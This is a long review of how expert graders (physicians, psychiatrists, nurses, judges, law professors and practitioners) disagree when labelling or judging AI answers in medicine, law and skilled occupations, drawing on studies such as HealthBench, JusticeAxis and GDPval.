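The physicians agreed as well on medically uncertain questions as on clear ones, but they were grading replies and did not have to resolve the uncertainty themselves. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can agree that a reply is good because it acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Pathologists, who have to commit to a diagnosis, find borderline cases harder. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, concordance was 75% overall but only 48% for atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous.

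The practical advice to give graders more information would help only a little, since the categories in the table explain just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. In the discharge case, for example, the two raters might disagree less if they knew whether the old man could read his scales and who sorted his tablets. Developers also can't easily find the disputed cases in advance. In HealthBench, a model that used features such as word count and reply length reached an AUC of only 0.58, and models that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. In the Chicago study, by contrast, a simple model could pick out many of the tweets that raters would disagree about.

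### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

In a smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked the graders why they disagreed. Three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 answers to invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. They rated eight aspects of each answer from 1 to 5, using detailed descriptions of every score, after spending 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

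Even after training, the three psychiatrists did not agree much. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, though only marginally more than about suicide and self-harm, which the paper presents as the subjects of greatest disagreement. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the group's by 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest figure. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD isn't large on a five-point scale, but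 it is statistically significant, and it is worrying that experts agreed least on subjects where a bad answer could do the most harm.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found that each had a consistent outlook. One put safety first and generally passed answers that couldn't hurt anyone, even if they did little good. This psychiatrist gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and could fail a safe answer if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. These scores averaged 3.76. The third emphasised culture and circumstances, since an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores, averaging 3.64.

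The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the answer included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. Very few did, and 332 of the 360 answers got a 2. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help. That psychiatrist's average score was 3.8. If a developer averages a 4 from one and a 2 from the other, the resulting 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

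Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but part of it comes from the scale. If asked separately whether the answer includes a reminder that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but a developer could then see what the disagreement was about and make a decision, which is impossible with only two "boundaries" scores.

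The paper also overstates how opposed the raters were. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper takes to mean that one rater scored high when the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters can produce a negative alpha by itself, and one of these raters gave nearly every answer the same mark. The scores for potential harm are even harder to interpret, because the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, about 4.7 and 4.8, and may have thought the answers either more dangerous or safer than the other raters did, depending on which description is right.

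### Do the two studies conflict?

Which physician does the grading seems to matter little in HealthBench, but it matters a great deal among the psychiatrists. These findings are compatible because graders can be equally strict and still disagree about which answers should pass. For example, two physicians might each pass 80 out of 100 answers, with one failing the 20 longest and the other failing the 20 shortest. They are equally strict, so strictness explains none of the variance, but they disagree on 40 answers.

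Borgohain and Mariathas describe this with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the variation that arises because some judges are stricter than others across the board, while pattern noise comes from judges responding differently to particular cases. HealthBench's 2.4% measures only level noise. When the researchers allowed for particular physicians being strict about particular criteria, about half of the 15.8% they had credited to the criteria shifted to this effect. That is roughly three times as much as overall strictness, and it is the same sort of difference that the psychiatrists had over boundaries.

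Grader selection also differed between the studies. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical outlooks, so we should expect them to disagree more than three picked at random. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, we can't tell whether a disagreement came from the outlook or the individual. HealthBench's graders also had an easier task, since they judged whether an answer met a specific criterion rather than rating its empathy on a five-point scale.

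Some of the disagreement in both studies may come from people giving different answers on different days, rather than from differences in outlook. HealthBench did not measure this, because no physician graded the same case twice. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at a biopsy they had called atypia gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, much of the apparent disagreement between two physicians would also appear if one physician graded the same case twice.

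### Physicians agree more on narrow questions

Other studies of physicians grading AI have found agreement ranging from near-perfect to none, and much of the difference comes from what the physicians were asked to judge. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in to the patient (kappa 0.94). In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They nearly always agreed that the physician's answer was better (alpha 0.94), but agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors (alpha 0.49). The expert found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, and the beginner found errors in four.

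In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians barely agreed on whether draft replies to patients were usable (ICC = 0.012). That judgment depends on how each physician likes to write to patients, so there may be little for them to agree about.

However, the ICC can be low even when raters disagree little, because it also falls when the answers are all about equally good. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts approved of most answers about emergency care, yet the ICC was around zero or below on all four scales. The three physicians in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reached an ICC of 0.85, but they were rating models whose average accuracy ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. As models improve and their answers become more similar in quality, the ICC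 will tend to fall even if physicians rate them just as carefully.

Labels taken from reference works can also be disputed. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used set of 16,577 photographs of skin disease whose labels came from captions in two online atlases. They asked 933 online workers with some medical knowledge whether each diagnosis was clearly wrong, and on that basis classed 32% as errors. Three practising dermatologists then checked a sample and agreed with the workers on only 67% of the diagnoses. The dermatologists' agreement with each other was also modest, with an alpha of 0.42, though it was 0.91 when they judged whether two photographs were near-duplicates.

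### Who is missing from the panel?

OpenAI has since released a harder benchmark that still relies on physicians. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses 525 conversations that physicians wrote with the company's tool for clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote each rubric and revised it until they resolved their disagreements. GPT-5.4 in that tool scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time, web access and a matching specialty. The researchers deliberately included more conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's models, which if anything should have lowered the models' scores.

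The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product is also open to pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications. The general public uses the ordinary version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It also says that physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and help define what "good" looks like, but it doesn't mention nurses, pharmacists or patients among the reviewers.

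*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Rwanda that gave people without medical degrees a larger role. In it, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions based on the patients they see. Nurses rejected about a fifth, some because the questions lacked information a clinician would need. Local general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, as did five AI models, and senior clinicians rated a sample on 11 scales. Every model scored higher than the local clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on a five-point scale.

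The health workers, who would have had to use the answers, did not rate them. This could matter, because Rutunda and colleagues think the raters preferred the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. The professor and the nurse had the same disagreement, and here the raters sided with the professor. We can't tell from the study whether a health worker standing beside a sick child would have preferred the shorter answer or been glad of the detail.

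The pay also reflects whose judgement counted as expert. The raters received $9.17 per assessment and the nurses about $0.48 for each question they screened. The health workers got travel costs and a smartphone. The tasks differed in length and difficulty, but only the health workers could have supplied the dataset's knowledge of what patients ask.

The researchers removed 18 of the 524 sampled questions because raters' scores still differed by more than a point, which makes the published results look more settled than the judgements were. A follow-up, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), compared six clinicians with five AI judges. Pairs of clinicians reached an average kappa of 0.32. The AI judges agreed more with one another, at 0.53, but were not a good substitute for the clinicians. They gave nearly all of about 3,000 answers a perfect score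 for freedom from demographic bias, while the Rwandan clinicians found bias in some answers. The best AI judge matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 scales.

### When nurses and patients grade the answers

Few studies have asked nurses and physicians to judge the same AI. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* surveyed staff who had used a tool that drafts replies to patients. Eight of 12 nurses agreed that it carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians and two of 14 medical assistants. The nurses also found it faster and more empathetic. Nurses and physicians may receive different messages, and a draft about a repeat prescription has less to get wrong than one about a new symptom, so we can't conclude that the nurses were less careful.

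Researchers sometimes let nurses set the standard when the subject is nursing. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, two oncology nurses with more than five years' experience graded the models' answers for correctness, clarity and conciseness. The nurse who picked answer B chose it for its conciseness, which has no direct equivalent among HealthBench's main categories.

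Patients have taken part more often, and their judgements differ from physicians'. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, both groups rated answers from ChatGPT and doctors about inflammatory bowel disease. They agreed that ChatGPT's answers were more complete. Physicians thought the doctors' answers were more accurate, while patients thought ChatGPT's were. Patients also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, but physicians didn't notice a difference. Physicians are the better judges of accuracy, since most patients have no way of checking it, but when they rate how empathetic an answer feels to a patient, they are estimating someone else's reaction.

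### Who can tell which patients will die?

Nurses and physicians often make predictions about the same patients, and what later happens to those patients serves as the outcome label. Researchers usually report the c-statistic, or AUC, which measures how well a forecaster ranked the patients by risk.

| Patients and prediction | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative care, death within 72 hours | 0.82 | 0.63 |
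| Intensive care in Ghent, death in the unit | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Patients on ventilators, survival to 28 days | 0.74 | 0.75 (senior), 0.78 (junior) |
| Intensive care in Shanghai, survival to 28 days | 64% correct | 90% correct |

The nurses' lead in palliative care comes from *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death*, in which only 27 patients had predictions from both professions and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). If the lead is real, it would fit the idea that people learn from frequent, quick feedback, because these nurses spend hours with dying patients and soon find out whether they were right. Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, found no significant difference among 162 patients in Ghent. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction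 in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, junior physicians did slightly better than nurses, but senior physicians did not. Both professions were too pessimistic about patients to whom they gave a 60% chance of survival or less, whose survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher than predicted.

*Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the one large gap between physicians and nurses. In that study, 18 physicians and 15 nurses at a Shanghai hospital predicted whether 312 patients would live. Percentage correct penalizes predicting death too readily more than the c-statistic does, so the nurses might have ranked the patients by risk quite well and still have been wrong about a third of them.

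The three intensive-care studies may also favour physicians, who have more say than nurses over whether treatment continues. If a physician expects a patient to die and stops the ventilator, the death counts as a correct prediction, but it isn't an independent test of the physician's judgement because the physician helped bring it about.

### Reading nurses' worry from their charts

A hospital can also use what nurses notice without asking them for a prediction. Nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when they are uneasy, and they may add a comment beside a reading. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely look at these comments, although there is evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the patient's vital signs change. The CONCERN system looks for such patterns in the electronic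 record, estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate, and shows the estimate to the whole team.

This avoids much of the difficulty with tacit knowledge, because the nurse never has to explain what worried her or choose a label. Her behaviour is the input, and earlier patients' outcomes show which patterns of behaviour deserve attention.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* sets out the plan for a year-long trial at two sites, in which researchers randomised patients by hospital unit. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 74 units and about 60,000 hospital stays. Patients on units with CONCERN had a 36% lower risk of death than those under usual care, and their stays were 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by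 25%, perhaps because staff recognised more patients in time to move them.

These are large effects, but the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an equally prominent warning based on vital signs alone. So we don't know how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge and how much from having a new alert. Nurses may also start to chart differently once they know a comment can raise a patient's score.

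### Pain that radiologists' grades don't explain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for features such as narrowed joints and bony growths on an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grades may leave out something in the knee that causes it.

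In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using patients' own reports of pain as the labels instead of radiologists' grades of severity. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported ten points more pain on average, a gap of about nine points would remain between patients with the same grade, and fewer than six between patients with the same prediction.

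The X-rays seem to contain information about these patients' pain that the standard grading system doesn't use. Researchers developed that system decades ago in white British populations. A network trained to copy the radiologists would not have learned to use this information either. Pierson and colleagues traced the benefit of their approach to the racial and economic diversity of the patients in their training data.

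The patients knew how much their knees hurt, which was all the researchers had asked them, but they were no better than radiologists at reading the images. The result also does not show what the network was responding to in the images, or whether surgery would relieve the pain it predicted. The second question matters because surgeons use severity grades to help decide who gets a new knee, and answering it would require outcomes from patients after their operations.

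### Scoring against a known diagnosis

Diagnosis offers a firmer standard, because later tests often show what the patient had. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* that month. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The company reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% and 47%.

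Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had introduced MAI-DxO in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which used only difficult cases from the same journal. The system was right in up to 85.5% of cases, compared with about 20% for physicians, who could not use reference materials. The correct answer was the final diagnosis in the published report, which often rests on a biopsy or another definitive test. An AI judge scored how close each answer was, which can involve deciding whether "lymphoma" counts as a match for a particular type of lymphoma. Another AI model released findings from the case only when asked. If a physician ordered a test that the report didn't mention, that model made up a plausible result.

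These labels are much less open to dispute than empathy ratings, but they come from an unusual set of patients. The journal publishes cases that somebody eventually solved, so the labels exclude patients whose illness remained unexplained. A final diagnosis also doesn't settle what to tell the patient or when to stop testing, and a ward nurse and a professor could still disagree about both.

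## Who sets the standard in law?

A biopsy can show which of two physicians was right about a tumour, but lawyers seldom have anything comparable. The nearest thing to an outcome label in law is a court's decision, which is itself a practitioner's judgement. Developers can treat that decision as correct, or they can use what the written law seems to require, what law professors consider a good answer, or what a law firm would be willing to send to a client. These standards sometimes lead to opposite answers in the same case.

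### Judges, students and GPT-4o decide the same appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. The briefs covered one easily understood point of law. Each judge received one of four versions. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question.

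The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant's character did. The rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With only about 15 judges for each defendant, that gap amounts to roughly seven people deciding differently. Spamann and Klöhn had also asked law professors to predict the result, and the professors, who had studied what judges write, expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons did discuss the precedent and policy considerations, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

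The judges may not have known what was influencing them, like the people in the electric shock experiment, or they may have known and left it out of their written reasons. Either way, a developer who turned those reasons into a rubric would award points for following precedent, which had no visible effect on the decisions, and no points for the one factor that did affect them.

When 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same appeal, they did the opposite, as Spamann and Klöhn reported in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). They also consulted the documents in a different pattern and wrote different kinds of reasons. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students:

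| Who decided the appeal | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant's character |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. The model would describe the defendant as sympathetic but treat this as legally irrelevant. One possible reason is that language models and law students both learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges give legal reasons for everything. Posner calls this the "official story" of law.

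The finding about precedent looks fairly secure. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 299 judges from seven countries, which again found no effect of precedent. The finding about sympathy is less secure, and judges aren't always more easily swayed than students by legally irrelevant facts. Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers* describes an experiment using a case in which a police officer leaked a job applicant's political activism to a family planning centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was for or against abortion. Judges with very different politics reached similar results, and practising lawyers did nearly as well, but law students were almost as biased as the general public.

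The safest conclusion for a developer is that students are a poor substitute for judges, even though they are cheaper and know much of the same law. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) reviewed the experiments and found that in most of them, lay people behaved very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks.

### Which state's law applies to a car accident?

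A court has some room to disagree with a weak precedent, so the war-crimes appeal had no single correct answer. Posner and Saran's next experiment used a case that was supposed to have one. When people from one US state crash their cars in another, a court may first have to decide which state's law governs the claim. Some states have a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others have an open standard, under which the judge weighs the connections and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

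Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide such a case. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which follows the rule, and others in South Dakota, which follows the standard. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

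They found "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In a 2021 version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann had called the evidence about rules stronger. This time sympathy had no detectable effect either. But many judges awarded full compensation even when the applicable law seemed to cap it. In a summary published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the researchers also report some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

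In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models reached the legally correct result every time, whether they applied the rule or the standard. The judges had reached it about half the time.

A judge who chose at random between Kansas and Nebraska law would score about half, and one who always awarded full compensation would score half too, because the design made each state's law correct in half of the versions. The headline figure would therefore be the same whether judges were confused or had a firm view about what injured people deserve. The lean towards plaintiffs suggests that at least some of the 61 had such a view. The lean may also exist outside the laboratory. TLB's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law* describes a study in which Klerman examined a database of real vehicle accident cases and found some evidence of bias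 towards plaintiffs in both state and federal courts.

### Did the judges make mistakes?

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, a definition they took from Klerman and Spamann. They acknowledge that this may be unfair to judges applying an open standard, who might be using the discretion it gives them. Whether the judges did badly therefore depends on which version of the case they had.

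In the Wyoming version, the applicable law depended only on where the accident happened, so a judge who applied the wrong state's law either misunderstood the rule or refused to follow it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says that the judges occasionally got facts wrong as well as law. Nobody would defend those errors as discretion. Some people would admire a judge who knowingly ignored a cap on damages because it seemed harsh, but he was still not applying Wyoming's rule. For a developer building a tool to tell people in Wyoming which law applies, GPT-5's answers make better labels than these judges' decisions.

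The South Dakota version is harder to grade because two careful lawyers could weigh the place of the accident against the parties' home state and reach different answers. GPT-5's perfect score there means that it agreed every time with the answer the researchers considered correct. Even so, there is little evidence that the judges were using their discretion wisely. Klerman and Spamann note in the summary for Lutzi that judges who were supposed to apply the open standard tended to decide as if the place-of-accident rule applied. That looks more like habit, or unfamiliarity with the standard, than a careful weighing of circumstances.

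The conditions may also have made the judges look worse than they are. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research a technical question, and parties can appeal a wrong decision. The experiment measured what a judge does alone in 50 minutes, which can fairly be compared with GPT-5 working alone but not with a court.

In the war-crimes appeal, it is much harder to defend the judges for being influenced by the defendant's character than for ignoring a weak precedent, which a court may have good legal grounds not to follow. Many legal systems let a judge consider character when choosing a sentence, but these judges were reviewing a ruling on a point of law. They also didn't mention the defendant's character in their reasons, so neither side could have challenged its influence on appeal.

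Posner nevertheless tends to side with the judges. In *Judge AI*, he and Saran suggest that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because it lets them depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Their main evidence that GPT-4o is the worse judge is its resemblance to the students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes. Most people would not, for many reasons, such as students' inexperience with witnesses and juries. That doesn't mean judges are better than students at everything, or that they are wise wherever they differ from students. Experienced judges appeared on Shanteau's list of experts who often perform poorly, and they seldom find out whether a lenient decision did any good.

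Showing that the departures were wise would require showing that they led to better results than following the law. Neither experiment could measure that, because the judges' decisions had no real consequences. Finding that judges depart in the same direction wouldn't help much either, because they could share a bias as easily as an insight. The disagreement is also partly about values, as it was between the nurse and the professor. People who care most about treating like cases alike will prefer GPT-5's record, while people who care most about avoiding harsh results may not. Posner and Saran likewise conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that legal philosophers have failed to settle for centuries.

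### What if the court's decision is the answer key?

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats what real courts decided as correct. The benchmark contains 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up three judgements. The first is the court's actual decision. The second applies the statute regardless of the circumstances. The third argues from the story of the case and gives legal grounds that the record doesn't support.

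A model reads the evidence, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents, and then produces a charge, an outcome and a sentence. The researchers check which of the three written judgements its result is closest to. They count a mismatch in the type of outcome, and they measure the gap between two sentences s and s′ as |log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)|, so that the difference between one year and two matters far more than the difference between 20 years and 21. These are the results for the 128 cases they used for evaluation:

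| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgement | Closest to the unsupported judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models were too rigid in 39 of their 53 errors. This fits what Posner and Saran found, although Gemini's tendency is small enough that it could be chance. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often erred by relying on unsupported grounds.

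But the commercial models seldom missed. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 94% of cases, which suggests that strong models can do more than recite statutes. It matched the court's exact sentence in 85% of them, which is surprisingly high given how much sentences for the same charge vary. The recordings of these cases were public, so the models may have read about some of them in training, even though the researchers replaced the participants' names.

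*JusticeAxis* also suggests that showing a model how courts decided similar cases may help where telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not. Tu and colleagues built a system around the Qwen model that collects notes on how courts have ruled in similar circumstances, and the share of cases in which its answer was closest to the court's rose from 55% to 85%. When they removed the notes, its errors shifted towards the statutory default. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a hint, but it would make sense if much of a judge's know-how consists of familiarity with earlier cases.

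The two answer keys treat judges in opposite ways. *Silicon Formalism* counts a judge's departure from the law as an error and a model's adherence to the law as correct. *JusticeAxis* treats the judge's decision as correct by definition, so a model that applies the statute more strictly than the court did is marked wrong, and any bias in the court's decisions becomes part of the key. That key may suit a defendant's lawyer, whose client needs to know what will happen to him rather than what should, but it would be a poor choice for a system that helps judges decide.

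### What 16 law professors prefer

Only law professors set the standard in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same textbook wrote questions like those first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers picked 40. Some asked what a case had held, some gave invented facts to analyse, and some asked what the law ought to be. The professors and two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, then wrote answers. NotebookLM had access to the textbook.

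The professors then compared a total of 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. All 16 professors preferred AI answers overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. The most successful professor's answers were chosen over AI answers about half the time, and the least successful professor's 3% of the time.

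Judges could also flag an answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors'. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the AI systems were safer than a typical professor but not safer than the most careful one.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard and not just personal taste, because two professors who saw the same pair often chose the same answer. Some agreement would arise anyway, because they all liked the AI answers. If each professor independently picked Gemini 76% of the time, two of them would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). They agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, but only about 65% for questions on invented facts and for those on legal doctrine. By this rough calculation, 65% is barely more than chance,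 although the researchers' own question-by-question comparison generally found a larger margin.

Oddly, professors agreed most about policy, where answers depend least on the law. They may share a sense of what a thoughtful answer sounds like. They also tended to prefer answers that were longer and harder to read, much as the cardiology professor picked the longer discharge advice. But length and style explain only part of the AI systems' lead, since the systems won more often than those features would predict.

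A particular group of academics set the standard. Of the 60 professors who had recently taught from the textbook, 16 took part, and they were more likely than the rest to have tenure and to work at one of the 14 most prestigious law schools. No practising lawyers or students judged the answers. That is reasonable for a study of what professors would give to students, but it becomes a problem if a developer treats "experts prefer the AI" as evidence about legal advice. A client with a broken contract may care more about what a lawsuit would cost and whether the other side is likely to settle.

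Salinas and colleagues found that another model, Llama-4 Maverick, could predict the majority's choice about as well as the most typical professor, and they used it to rank further systems without consulting the professors. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and all the AI systems ranked above the professors. The researchers suggest that law schools could also train small preference models on their own professors' choices to adjust an AI tutor to the local standard.

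### What practising lawyers mark

Lawyers in practice tend to put more weight on whether an answer's sources exist. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system invented, so a fluent answer with a false citation can be worse than no answer. *The LinksAI English law benchmark*, from the large London law firm Linklaters, has 50 questions from ten areas of practice, each hard enough to need a specialist two years after qualifying. Answers get up to ten marks for substance, citations and clarity, with clarity worth two. The best model scored 4.4 in October 2023. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 by early 2025, but Linklaters still advised against using it for English law without expert supervision.

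Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has its own test, BigLaw Bench. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) describes a custom rubric for each task that adds points for meeting the task's requirements and subtracts them for errors such as invented facts. The test also scores whether a reader can verify the sources. GPT-5 reached 89% in August 2025, up from 84% for o3.

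The tasks and models differ, so these scores don't show that Linklaters' lawyers are stricter than Harvey's rubrics. But the two organisations have opposite interests, because a law firm sells the supervision it says AI needs and Harvey sells the AI. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for public bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to run independent benchmarks with expert help.

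Practitioners also graded the answers in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a body that hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One judge remarked that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The researchers also had another AI model grade the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the judges'.

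So an AI grader could stand in for American contracts professors but not for Polish judges. Models may have absorbed the academic standard and not the practical one, which would fit Posner's view that they learn the official story. But the Polish study also used a different language, different models and a whole exam, including a written judgement in the proper form, and these differences could also explain the result. To find out, researchers would need professors and practising lawyers to grade the same answers, then compare how well an AI grader predicts each group's grades.

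### When the law asks what ordinary people think

Lawyers of either kind may be the wrong people to ask on some questions. Courts often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would have thought or done, for example in an accident or a dispute with a landlord. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, in which a law professor and two computer scientists tested whether chatbots make these judgements the way people do. The chatbots came close to people's judgements in some areas but showed what Duke Today calls worrisome trends.

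If "reasonable" means what most people would do, a sample of the public provides better labels than a panel of professors or judges, who are richer and better educated than most of the people they would be describing. But courts sometimes use the word to mean what people ought to do. If most drivers look at their phones, a developer who surveyed drivers would learn that this is normal, but a court could still find it careless and hold a driver liable.

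## Who sets the standard in the trades and other work learned on the job?

Doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, so the practitioners whom developers consult in medicine and law usually have credentials. People learn many other jobs mainly by doing them, so developers who want experts in those jobs have to look for experience instead. For GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations ranging from lawyers to order clerks, OpenAI had people who had done each job write its tasks and judge the answers.

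### Concierges judge concierges

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experts with at least four years' experience in the occupation and an average of 14. The experts based the tasks on their own past work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn some notes and screenshots into a printable guide to taking reservations.

For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation judged whether a model's work or a human professional's was better, without knowing who had produced each. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. In 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. An updated summary of *GDPval* from 2026 gives a figure of about 74% for the top model.

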